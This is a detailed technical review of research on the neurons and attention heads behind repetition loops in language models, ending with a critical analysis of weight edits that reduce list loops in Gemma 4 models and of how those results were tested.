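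In Gemma-2B, the number of repetition neurons per layer had two peaks in the same layers as induction heads, and one of these was also a peak for self-finding heads. But induction heads were most numerous in layer 14 of 18, and repetition neurons in the last layer. In Pythia and LLaMA, the distribution of repetition neurons across layers did not match that of induction heads well, though some of the neurons' early peaks matched those of self-finding heads. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that early repetition neurons respond to self-finding heads and that later ones have different roles.

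Comparing the layers where attention heads and repetition neurons peak can't establish whether the heads influence the neurons. A head's output stays in the residual stream, so it can affect a neuron many layers later, even if the two peak in different layers. A peak in the same layer does not show a connection either. In Pythia, a head cannot influence any neuron in its own layer, because the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input.

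### Ablating the heads

Doan and colleagues ablated heads as well as neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They gave the model sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated four times, and ranked the heads by a "prefix-matching" score based on their attention to earlier copies. They treated the top 3%, or 31 heads, as the induction heads.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* defines this score in two incompatible ways. One definition uses attention to the token that should come next, which would select induction heads. The other uses attention to the previous copy of the current token, which would select self-finding heads. The paper probably used the first, which is the usual definition, but the difference matters for any claim about where the neurons' signal comes from.

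They then set the attention weights of the 31 heads to zero and repeated the tests in which the model labels pattern items "Foo" and other items "Bar". These are the changes with ten examples in the prompt, next to the changes in accuracy from ablating 250 late-layer repetition neurons:

| Task | Pattern recall, heads ablated | Non-pattern recall, heads ablated | Accuracy, heads ablated | Accuracy, late neurons ablated |
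|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | −0.77 | +0.15 | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| Three identical letters | −0.77 | +0.19 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Same in both directions | −0.75 | +0.38 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Fruit, animal | −0.53 | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Vegetable, vehicle | −0.63 | +0.18 | −0.22 | −0.19 |

Ablating 31 random heads changed recall by no more than 0.06 in either class, so the damage was specific to the selected heads. (In one passage, the paper attributes the collapse to removing three heads, but the numbers it gives there are those for 3% of heads.)

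Ablating only the top ten heads hardly changed pattern recall on the three letter tasks, but non-pattern recall fell by 0.38 to 0.47. The model apparently answered "Foo" too often, whereas with 31 heads ablated it answered "Foo" too rarely. Accuracy on each letter task fell further than it did with 250 late neurons ablated, although Doan and colleagues call the effect of ablating ten heads modest. Pattern recall alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the model recognises repetition.

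The heads may also do more than find repeated tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which compute a representation of the task that the examples illustrate. In 12 models, learning from examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. If some of the 31 heads that Doan and colleagues removed also represent the task, removing them may have damaged the model's representation of the task rather than its ability to detect the pattern.

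A more precise intervention would leave each head in place and block only the attention that implements copying. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) used such an "attention knockout" to disable specific induction patterns in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, the source of these tasks.

In the looping test, ablating the top 3% of heads at the onset sharply reduced the number of loops, but ablating more heads brought some of them back. Doan and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of heads is responsible. That would explain why ablating more heads doesn't reduce looping further, but not why looping increases again. The additional ablation may damage the model more generally, since Lee and colleagues found that pruned models loop more. Alternatively, some of the additional heads may normally reduce repetition.

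### Do the heads activate the neurons?

Doan and colleagues also ablated the 31 heads and the 250 late repetition neurons together. Pattern recall fell by more than 0.90 in three of the five tasks, and by as much as 0.96. Ablating random heads and random neurons together had almost no effect on recall.

They interpret this as evidence that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) already presents it as a finding that the neurons often act downstream of induction heads and amplify the signal to copy.

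Ablating the heads and neurons together did more harm than ablating the heads alone. This fits two parallel routes at least as well as a strict cascade, in which the heads affect the answer only through the neurons. In a strict cascade, removing all of the relevant heads would leave the neurons with no signal to pass on, so ablating the neurons as well would do no further harm. An induction head can raise the score of the next token directly, because its output goes into the residual stream, which the final matrix converts into token scores.

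Ablating both the heads and the neurons lowers recall by about as much as a rough calculation predicts if they are parallel routes with no connection between them. The calculation assumes that the unmodified model labels 97% of the alternating sequences correctly (an invented figure) and that each ablation independently destroys a fixed share of the correct answers. Ablating the heads reduces recall to 0.20, or 21% of its original value, and ablating the neurons reduces it to 0.54, or 55%. Ablating both should therefore leave 21% × 55%, or about 12%, of the original recall, which is a drop of 0.86. The same calculation predicts drops of 0.89 and 0.91 for the other two letter tasks, which are also close to the measured drops.

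This does not rule out a cascade either. Other heads probably carry the signal too, so some of it could still reach the neurons after the 31 heads are ablated. Ablating the neurons as well would then do additional harm, even if every head acted through those neurons.

To separate the two explanations, one could record the neurons' activations while the heads are off. One could also ablate the heads but artificially hold the neurons at the activations they normally have during repetition. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a loop:

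| Experiment | Strict cascade | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the heads and record the neurons | The neurons return to their activity before the onset | The neurons stay active |
| Ablate the heads but hold the neurons at their usual activity during repetition | The loop continues | The loop is still weakened |

The heads could both activate the neurons and promote copying directly. The neurons would then stop activating in the first experiment, but restoring them in the second would bring back only part of the repetition. Doan and colleagues did neither experiment. They also tested the joint ablation only on the labelling tasks, so it is unknown how many loops would remain after it.

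### Tracing the signal in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues did run the first of these experiments, but on entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. One of these, neuron 2378, makes the model less certain about repeated text.

When an attention head has nothing to copy, it often puts most of its attention on the first token of the text. Stolfo and colleagues switched off three induction heads by forcing them to attend only to that token. Switching off the strongest head reduced neuron 2378's mean activation on the second copy of a passage from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy. Switching off non-induction heads from the same layers had little effect.

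To test what kind of signal the neuron receives, they also replaced the strongest head's output at every position with its average output during repetition, rather than switching the head off. This average retains the information that copying is under way but not which token to copy. The neuron's activation stayed at about 8, so the neuron mostly responds to a general signal that the text is repeating.

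The same average had little effect when Stolfo and colleagues inserted it during the first copy. The neuron must therefore depend on something else too, perhaps a signal from other heads that the current token has appeared before. The induction heads seem to affect the neuron indirectly. For five of the six entropy neurons studied, the heads' direct contribution was weak or lowered the neuron's activation, while the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and a last-layer attention head contributed strongly. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these later components pass on the induction heads' signal and reverse its sign.

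This is good evidence that induction heads can activate late neurons during repetition. It makes the first half of the cascade more plausible in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the second half does not follow, because neuron 2378 works against copying. Neurons can also differ in when they activate. Neuron 2870 is strongly active only for the first few tokens of a repeated passage, when copying is still risky. For example, the next "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" could introduce someone else.

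Other neurons in the last layer have the opposite effect, making the model more confident when text repeats. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues studied six neurons that adjust each token's score according to how common the token is. Four became more active during the second copy of a passage, and preventing this rise in three of them made the model less certain. The activation difference would give these neurons and neuron 2378 high scores, so ablating the top-ranked neurons could remove both a cause of the loop and a restraint on it.

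These effects are probably weaker in ordinary text than in copied passages. Stolfo and colleagues found that preventing the rise in neuron 2378's activation reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 20% for six-token phrases that happened to recur in web text, compared with 70% for the copied passages.

### Loops that do not start with copying

Some loops may survive because they do not depend on copying when they begin. Mahaut and Franzon found that Pythia-1.4B was confident from the start when a loop followed ordinary prose, but not when the same loop followed repeated examples. They also looked at which attention heads favoured the loop in each condition.

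A linear map trained for each head turns the head's output into a prediction of the next token. The head's score compares the token that would continue the loop with the most probable token that would break it. A positive score means that the head favours continuing the loop, and a negative score means the opposite.

Head 4 in layer 4 and head 9 in layer 9 were important in both conditions. When the prompt contained the repeated examples, these heads favoured the loop early. After ordinary prose, their scores peaked only once the text contained two copies of the repeated sequence. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that in the second case the loop itself provides the examples that trigger copying.

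Other heads favoured the loop in only one condition. Head 12 in layer 8 favoured it after ordinary prose, with a score of about 0.15, but opposed it after the repeated examples. Head 2 in layer 10 favoured it strongly only after the examples. Most heads favoured the loop a little after ordinary prose, and none clearly opposed it. After the examples, most heads were neutral, and a growing number favoured a different token.

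This could explain part of Hiraoka and Inui's result. They ablated the neurons from the start of the second copy, when the text contains only one complete copy, so the two shared heads would not yet have peaked. If the repetition neurons depend on such heads, other influences may already be enough to start the loop. In that case, some of the 70% of loops for which they sought another cause would start without copying and then be sustained by it.

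However, the scores are not causal evidence, because Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate the heads. They trained each map to match the model's final prediction, so a head can score highly because its output is correlated with the loop, even if removing it would change nothing. The pattern was similar in Pythia-6.9B, which they ran at reduced precision, but Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions.

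The two kinds of loop also responded differently to sampling. One loop repeated a download title for a *Mortal Kombat* film. When it followed repeated examples, it stayed the same under top-p sampling at thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. When it followed ordinary text, the model repeated a different film title at 0.2, and at 0.6 it moved on to a sentence about superhero films. In general, loops that followed examples kept their wording better, especially when the prompt contained several copies. An intervention that works on one kind of loop should therefore be tested on the other.

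*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes a similar division. It attributes repetition from examples to a specialised circuit of heads and MLPs that develops late in training. Natural repetition appears much earlier in training and involves attention collapsing onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, rather than a dedicated circuit. If so, there may be no small set of neurons whose removal would prevent natural loops from starting.

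### A repeated word that looks like the start of a text

Neurons can also become active during repetition without promoting or restraining it. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied almost the opposite of a loop, in which a model that is supposed to keep repeating one word drifts into unrelated text. They traced this failure to the circuit that makes attention heads attend to the first token, known as an attention sink, when no other token is relevant.

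In the first stage of the circuit in LLaMA-2-7B, heads in the first attention layer put more attention on other tokens than on the current one. The first token has no others before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. In the second stage, an MLP neuron responds to this output by adding very large values to the token's residual stream, and later heads put much of their attention on that token.

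A long run of one word can activate the same circuit. A head's output is a weighted average of one vector v per token, with weights that add up to 1. In the first layer, v depends only on the token and not on its position. For the first token, the average is simply its own v. For a word at the end of a long run, preceded by some other text, it is

output = (1 − ε)v + εp

where ε is the total weight on the other text and p is that text's weighted average. As the run gets longer, ε approaches 0 and the output approaches v, just as if the word stood at the start of the text. The MLP neuron becomes active again, and the repeated words wrongly become attention sinks.

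When Yona and colleagues set these "sink neurons" to zero, the unusually large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated words. They also found sink neurons in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, but the way the first attention layer identifies the first token was specific to LLaMA-2. Some words did not become sinks no matter how often they were repeated.

Few of the neurons that Hiraoka and Inui selected are probably sink neurons. The circuit needs a long run of the same token, whereas most of their loops repeat a phrase or sentence, and their window covers only 30 tokens after the onset. But in a loop of a single word, a sink neuron could show a large activation difference even though it tends to disrupt the repetition.

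LLaMA-2-7B shows how varied such neurons can be, because three studies have found neurons in it that respond to repeated text or affect it:

| Neurons | Layer, counted from 0 | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sink neurons 7890 and 10411 (Yona and colleagues) | 1 | Make the first token, or a long run of one word, attract attention |
| Five translation neurons (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 7 to 16 | Switching them off reduced looping translations by about 22% |
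| Entropy neurons (Stolfo and colleagues) | 31 | Change how certain the model is, with little effect on which token it ranks first |

The translation neurons are the only ones in the table whose removal is known to reduce loops.

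## Editing neuron weights to stop list loops in Gemma 4

In most of the experiments on older models, ablating neurons left more than half of the loops in place. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and its revised version, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, report much larger reductions in four of Google's Gemma 4 models. The researchers, who work at EdgeRunner AI, permanently changed the weights of selected neurons and then counted loops in complete answers. They chose the edits and counted the loops using the same prompts, so the counts probably overstate how well the edits work on other prompts.

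### Lists that get stuck

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models with a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Lazaridis and colleagues studied four of them. E2B and E4B are small models with effective sizes of 2.3 and 4.5 billion parameters, and 31B is the largest. The fourth, 26B-A4B (26B for short), is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. Among open models that use all their parameters for every token, 31B had the highest rating in June 2026 on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

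All four models can get stuck in a loop when a prompt asks for a long factual list. In one example, E2B had to list the 88 constellations in alphabetical order. Entries 45 to 47 were Vela, Volans and Virgo, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

Lazaridis and colleagues write that this list begins correctly, but Vela should be number 85. The model had already skipped about 40 names, so it had almost reached the end of the alphabet with 41 places left to fill. Stopping the loop would not restore the missing names, and a count of loops does not measure whether the list is complete.

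In a soft loop, the list keeps its form and the numbers keep rising, but many entries have the same content. In a tight loop, the model repeats exactly the same tokens until it reaches the length limit. The larger models often get into tight loops while thinking. For example, 31B gets stuck on the title of an episode of *The Wire*, repeating "S1E6: The Detail ... no."

The main test used eight prompts, each for a different list. Besides the constellations, the lists were the episodes of *Firefly*, the episodes of *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, US presidents, Marvel films, EU member states and noble gases. Each model answered every prompt with eight random seeds, both with thinking on and with it off, which gives 64 answers per mode. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and limited each answer to 1,536 tokens.

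The unedited models looped in 51 of 512 answers, all to the prompts about constellations, *Firefly* and *The Wire*. The other five prompts can therefore only show whether an edit causes new loops. The first version of the paper reports a 95% loop rate for 31B on *The Wire*, but in this test the model looped on that prompt in five of eight answers with thinking on and in none with thinking off.

Rewording the prompts, running the models in different software, and changing most sampling settings did not remove the problem. A repetition penalty helped. It lowers the score of every token that has already appeared by dividing positive scores by the penalty and multiplying negative ones by it. With a penalty of 1.3, a token that scores 13.0 drops to 10.0, so an unused token at 10.5 now ranks above it.

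A repetition penalty can ruin text that needs to repeat itself. The researchers asked E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. With a penalty of 1.3, 22 answers ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of these contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model replaced the standard command `writeln!` with `writable!`, which does not exist. A penalty of 1.15 caused no such damage on this prompt, and 31B wrote sound code at all three settings tested. The researchers edited the weights hoping to stop loops without this side effect, and the edited E4B passed all 30 runs without a penalty.

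### How the detector works

The detector checks for tight loops by searching for a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats exactly. It checks for soft loops by removing the numbering from each line and counting how many lines are then identical. Hiraoka and Inui's test, which requires the same ten tokens to recur, would miss the list of constellations because the numbers change.

The soft-loop check can also flag text that isn't looping. When 31B lists the constellations while thinking, it often ends by checking the last letters of the alphabet: "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". In a separate test with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the detector flagged 17 of 24 answers from the unedited 31B at each limit. A manual check found that four of the 17 were complete lists with this ending and the other 13 (76%) were real loops.

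These false alarms may also affect the main test. Five of the 13 loops that the detector found in the unedited 31B with thinking on were soft loops on the constellations prompt. If those five were false alarms of the same type, the model looped only eight times, and part of the edit's apparent success came from removing a useful check.

The detector also misses loops that repeat long passages. In 400 answers from a Qwen model, a second detector flagged 110 that the first did not, and the repeated passage was typically about 320 characters long.

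### Finding the neurons

For each Gemma model, Lazaridis and colleagues used a single looping answer, written with thinking on. This was a *Firefly* answer for E4B and 31B, a constellations answer for E2B and a *Wire* answer for 26B. They set the output of the attention part or the MLP of one layer at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of the loop's next token. A fall in probability means that part of the layer was promoting the loop, and a rise means it was suppressing it. In 26B, for example, removing the attention output of layer 16 lowered the probability by 0.237, while removing the MLP output of layer 26 raised it by 0.143.

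This test pointed to layer 18 in E4B, layer 36 in 31B and layers 13 to 15 in E2B, counting from 0. The researchers then scored every MLP neuron in a candidate layer:

S_n = − Σ_p a_n(p) · g_n(p)

Here a_n(p) is the neuron's activation (its gated product) at position p in the text, and g_n(p) is the gradient of the loop token's log-probability with respect to that activation. Setting the activation to zero changes it by −a_n(p), so −a_n(p) · g_n(p) estimates the resulting change in the log-probability. The sum runs over all measured positions.

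A negative score therefore means that the neuron supports the loop, because zeroing it should make the loop token less probable. A positive score means that it suppresses the loop. These invented neurons each have one measured position, where the loop token has a probability of 0.50:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Score | Predicted probability after zeroing | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
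| D | 2.0 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.37 | supports it |
| E | 2.0 | −0.10 | +0.20 | 0.61 | suppresses it |
| F | −3.0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.43 | supports it |

Neurons D and E are equally active but have opposite effects. Neuron F has a negative activation but still supports the loop, because it subtracts something that would have made the loop token less probable.

The score is an approximation because it uses the gradient at a single point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of such estimates into a quadratic term and a remainder. The quadratic term accounts for most of the error and takes one extra calculation to find. Lazaridis and colleagues used the uncorrected scores to choose candidates, then edited the weights and had the model write complete answers to all eight prompts.

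The researchers tried zeroing, shrinking, enlarging and inverting the output weights of the chosen neurons. These edits affect every token of every answer, whereas Hiraoka and Inui ablated neurons only from the onset of repetition. Editing the weights can therefore influence how the model enters a loop, but it can also do more damage to ordinary text.

### The edits and their results

The researchers compared the candidates first by the number of loops and then by the largest drop on any benchmark. The table shows the edits they selected and the number of loops in 64 answers before and after each edit.

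| Model | Edit | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Invert one neuron in layer 10, amplify one in layer 12 | 6 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| E4B | Zero three neurons in layer 18 | 6 → 0 | 8 → 2 |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 13 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 26B | Switch off three experts in layers 21 and 22 | 6 → 2 | 4 → 1 |

Across all four models, the number of loops fell from 51 to 6. E4B is perhaps the most striking case, because zeroing three of its 430,080 MLP neurons removed 12 of its 14 loops.

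These counts come from only eight random seeds, a small sample of the answers a model could give, and Lazaridis and colleagues picked each edit because it did well on those seeds. On new prompts and seeds, a one-neuron edit that had removed all 13 loops in E2B reduced the count only from six to four. The researchers call the original counts exact and free of sampling error because they fixed the seeds, but this means only that someone who repeats the experiment with the same seeds should get the same numbers.

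The result for 26B could also be partly luck. The model looped ten times before the edit and three times after it. If the edit made no difference, 13 loops would split at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. With thinking off, the edited 31B model looped once, on *Firefly*. This loop is new, because the unedited model looped on *Firefly* with a different seed.

To look for damage, the researchers tested the edited models on instruction following, science questions, common misconceptions and school mathematics. No score fell by more than about one percentage point for any selected edit. They excluded a sixth benchmark, MMLU, because its 16-token limit cut Gemma off before it gave an answer. Like the benchmarks in the translation study, these tests do not measure whether a model can still copy a long text exactly.

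### Inverting a neuron in E2B

All 13 loops in E2B were soft, and 12 of them were on the constellations prompt. The researchers first zeroed the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported the loop. Four loops remained, and they settled on different constellations with different seeds. Reversing the sign of just one of these neurons, number 3513, removed all 13 loops.

| Edit to E2B | Loops in 128 answers | Largest benchmark drop (points) | Mean benchmark change, up or down (points) |
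|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | – | – |
| Zero three neurons in layer 10 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Multiply neuron 3513 by −1 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Multiply neuron 3513 by −0.8 and neuron 3838 in layer 12 by 3 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Inverting a neuron has a stronger effect than zeroing it. If a neuron adds 1.0 to the score of the loop token, zeroing it lowers the score by 1.0, while multiplying its output weights by −1 lowers the score by 2.0. When several neurons raise the score of the same token, inverting one of them can be enough to stop the loop even when zeroing it is not.

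Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that after zeroing, the model still produces the repeated name through other neurons in layer 10. Zeroing cannot change those neurons' activity at the same token, because all neurons in a layer take the same input. They may have supported the loop all along, or become more active later, once the text had changed.

Later layers can compensate at the same token, though *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this compensation as imperfect and noisy. In the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these counteracted it. If loops behave similarly, this would help explain why inversion works.

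Suppose that neuron 3513 adds 1.0 to the score of "Volans", later neurons that oppose it subtract 0.4, and everything else gives "Volans" a lead of 0.3 over the best alternative. If the later neurons respond in proportion, these are the results:

| Multiplier for neuron 3513 | Neuron 3513 | Later neurons | Everything else | Lead of "Volans" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
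| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.32 | +0.3 | −0.18 |
| −1 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Zeroing the neuron also stops the later neurons from counteracting it, so "Volans" keeps a small lead. After inversion, the later neurons promote "Volans", but too weakly to offset the reversed neuron.

Inverting a neuron also reverses its contribution to ordinary text, which may be why instruction following fell by 2.6 points. The selected edit uses a milder inversion and triples the output of neuron 3838, which suppresses the loop. Its largest benchmark drop is 0.74 points. Lazaridis and colleagues credit the amplified neuron with restoring the balance, but they changed both settings at once and list no result for the milder inversion alone, so the improvement could come from either change.

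### The best layer to edit in E2B

The loop signal was strongest in layers 13 to 15, not in layer 10. In the looping answer that the researchers analysed, E2B was stuck on Scorpius and gave "Scor", the start of the name, a probability of 0.99997. Removing the MLP output of layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, removing the attention output of layer 14 lowered it almost to zero, and removing the MLP output of layer 15 lowered it to 0.002. No other layer had much effect.

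But editing neurons worked best outside these layers. The researchers tried every layer from 8 to 20 and counted loops in complete answers. Layer 10 was the only one where editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without lowering benchmark scores. Zeroing loop-supporting neurons in layer 15 was worse than leaving the model alone, because the model switched to repeating another constellation.

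Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had warned about this gap in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If editing a component changes a behaviour, the component can affect that behaviour, but it may not be the best place to intervene. Layers 13 to 15 seem to write whichever name the model has selected. An earlier layer can influence which name the model selects, or whether it selects one at all.

Zeroing neuron 3513 at a single position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that the neuron has only a tiny effect on each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens. However, this measurement cannot show that the effect is tiny, because the probability was so close to 1 that it would hardly move even if the scores changed substantially.

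We can see this by converting the probability of "Scor", p, into its lead over all other tokens combined, ln(p / (1 − p)). At 0.99997 the lead is 10.4. If the probability fell by 0.0001, to 0.99987, the lead would be 8.9, so the neuron could contribute up to 1.5 without the test showing a drop of more than 0.0001. Taking 1.5 away from a token with a probability of 50% would lower it to 18%. The neuron might therefore have most of its effect at a few points where several names are still likely, rather than adding a small amount at every token. Measuring its effect at those points would help decide between the two explanations.

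### Prompt-specific neurons in 31B

The larger 31B needed a much broader edit. Lazaridis and colleagues scored the 21,504 neurons in layer 36 on a *Firefly* loop and on a *Wire* loop, then compared several ways of combining the two rankings. These are the best results with thinking on:

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Loops in 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 |
| High-ranking for both prompts | 10 to 33 | 9 to 11 |
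| Top 200 for either prompt | 367 | 6 |
| Top 1,000 for *The Wire* | 1,000 | 4 |
| Top 1,000 by the sum of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| Top 1,000 by the higher of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| Top 1,000 for *Firefly* and top 100 for *The Wire* | 1,062 | 0 |

Editing only the neurons that ranked high for both prompts worked worst. The researchers attribute this to the loops repeating different titles. The model often gets stuck on "The Message" with the *Firefly* prompt and on "The Detail" with the *Wire* prompt. A neuron that favours one title may have no effect on the other, so selecting only the shared neurons leaves out many that sustain each loop. The selected edit includes the highest-ranked neurons for each prompt. In translation, by contrast, Wang and colleagues stopped more loops when they selected only the neurons shared by several language directions.

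The overlap between the two lists supports the idea that the loops use partly different neurons. The selected edit combines the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* with the top 100 for *The Wire*. It changes 1,062 different neurons, so 38 of the 100 for *The Wire* are also on the *Firefly* list and 62 are not. The loops still have many neurons in common, since two random lists of these sizes would share only about five.

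However, the comparison does not prove that shared neurons are the wrong target, because the edits differ so much in size. The researchers zeroed at most 33 shared neurons, but up to 1,062 neurons with the other methods. Ranking neurons by the sum of both scores also favours those that matter for both prompts, and this method left only one loop when the edit was large enough. Separating the effects of selection and size would require comparing 33 shared neurons with the top 33 for each prompt, or with 33 split between the two prompts.

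### Switching off experts in 26B

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large MLPs with many small ones, called experts. In each layer of 26B, a router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token and adds up their weighted outputs. The layer also has a shared MLP that processes every token. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 704 neurons for each expert and 2,112 for the shared MLP. The eight chosen experts together have 5,632 neurons, so the shared MLP accounts for about 27% of the neurons each token uses.

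Editing the shared MLP did too much harm. Zeroing 100 of its neurons lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 34 percentage points with thinking on. Zeroing only 30 or 40 still cost 5 to 11 points on mathematics and question answering. The researchers therefore looked for experts that the router chooses more often during a loop:

expert score = share of loop tokens sent to the expert − share of earlier tokens sent to it

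They calculated this from one answer about *The Wire*, with 1,291 tokens before the loop and 209 inside it. Before the loop, the router sent less than 6% of the tokens to each of the three experts that they later switched off, slightly below the average of 6.25% (8 in 128) for all experts. Inside the loop, each of the three received more than 60% of the tokens.

This contrast resembles the activation difference and has a similar weakness. The loop repeats an 11-token phrase, so the 209 tokens are about 19 copies of the same phrase. An expert that normally handles seven of those 11 tokens would reach 64% even if it did nothing to cause the repetition. A better comparison would use the same phrase in a text that does not loop.

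The complete answers are more direct evidence. Switching off the three experts ended all five loops on *The Wire* with thinking on, although loops on *Firefly* rose from one to two. Switching off five or ten experts did not reduce tight loops any further, because the model started repeating other phrases instead.

The three experts together contain 2,112 neurons, about twice as many as the researchers zeroed in 31B. The edit is always active, so whenever the router sends a token to one of these experts, in any text, the model loses that expert's contribution. Switching the experts off only when a loop seemed to be starting would have required a detector that runs while the model generates text, and Lazaridis and colleagues wanted edited weights that users could load in place of the originals.

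## Held-out tests and random controls for the Gemma 4 edits

On the prompts and seeds that Lazaridis and colleagues used to choose their edits, loops in the four Gemma 4 models fell from 51 to 6 in 512 answers, a reduction of 88%. On new prompts and seeds, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, a reduction of 74%. Most of the reduction on the new prompts came from E4B and 31B. The single-neuron edit that had stopped every loop in E2B on the original prompts had little effect on the new ones.

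### Why the first counts were too good

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review papers, calls this problem circular analysis, or "double dipping". It means using the same data to choose what to test and to run the test.

An edit can appear to prevent loops by chance. The models sample their answers, so an edit that changes one early token can completely change the rest of the answer. Even an edit with no tendency to prevent loops will therefore prevent some loops and cause others, and if many such edits are tested, the best one will look useful.

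For E2B, this kind of luck cannot explain much. If the researchers had tried 50 edits that had no effect on looping, and each answer had looped at the rate they observed for its prompt and thinking mode, the edits would have left an average of 13 loops, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The luckiest of the 50 would have left about nine loops, whereas the single-neuron edit left none.

The other source of error is the choice of prompts. Twelve of E2B's 13 loops came from one prompt, identically worded each time. An edit might reliably stop the model from settling on "Volans" after that wording but not prevent loops that arise differently. New prompts might reveal this problem, which more seeds would not.

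In the first version of the paper, Lazaridis and colleagues overstated their results by concluding that the edits "eliminate fast-commit loops at normal budgets across all four models", although some loops remained in three of the models. (Fast-commit loops are the tight and soft loops that appear within the usual length limit.) In the revised version, they treat those loop counts as development results and write that their method does not identify a universal loop circuit.

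### The frozen test

For the held-out test, the researchers froze the edits and had each model answer six prompts with eight new seeds, with thinking on and off. Four prompts were rephrased versions of the ones about *Firefly*, *The Wire*, the constellations and the original Pokémon. The other two asked for all US states and all chemical elements. This gave 96 answers per model before editing and 96 after, with the same sampling settings and length limit as in the earlier runs.

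The table shows the loops they counted, with 95% Wilson intervals that treat every answer as independent.

| Models | Loops | 95% interval for the loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, unedited | 6 of 96 | 2.9% to 13.0% |
| E4B, unedited | 18 of 96 | 12.2% to 27.7% |
| 26B and 31B together, unedited | 22 of 192 | 7.7% to 16.7% |
| All four, unedited | 46 of 384 | 9.1% to 15.6% |
| All four, edited | 12 of 384 | 1.8% to 5.4% |

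For each of the four models, the intervals before and after editing do not overlap, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to random variation between seeds.

However, the two new lists never produced a loop, even in the unedited models, so they can show whether an edit causes loops but not whether it prevents them. All the evidence of a benefit comes from new wordings of old questions. The edits have not been tested for whether they would stop loops in other lists, such as Shakespeare's plays or the moons of Saturn.

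The detector also makes mistakes. In a blind check of 81 outputs, a human reader confirmed 88% of the loops it flagged, and it found 82% of the loops the reader identified. These errors matter most if an edit changes the kind of repetition, because the count could then fall while the model keeps repeating itself in a form the detector misses.

### Many answers, but few prompts

The intervals in the table are too narrow, because answers to the same prompt tend to loop or not loop together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which all answers in a group agree and the group counts as only one observation. Each Gemma model's 96 answers would then count as six observations.

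Lazaridis and colleagues therefore also resampled whole prompts, which widens the intervals. This means drawing six prompts at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and calculating the change in loops for that set. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which prompts were in the test.

With so few prompts, the method often cannot rule out a change of zero. Suppose that a model loops on only some of the six prompts, and that the edit stops all of these loops. A resample that happens to contain none of the looping prompts shows no change at all. How often this happens depends on the number of looping prompts:

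| Looping prompts (of six) | Resamples with no looping prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

A 95% interval normally leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resampled results. If a model loops on only one or two prompts, its interval must therefore include zero, even if the edit is perfect. Nearly all of E2B's original loops were on one prompt. If its held-out loops are similarly concentrated, no edit to E2B could have produced an interval that excludes zero.

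Even if a model looped on all four rephrased prompts and the edit reduced looping on every one, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Formulas that adjust the error bars for groups don't solve the problem either, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that they can also fail on small tests. The remedy is to test more prompts on which the unedited model loops, which would help much more than running more seeds on the same six.

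### What happened to the one-neuron edit

Reversing E2B's neuron 3513 had stopped all 13 loops on the selection set. The held-out results were much weaker:

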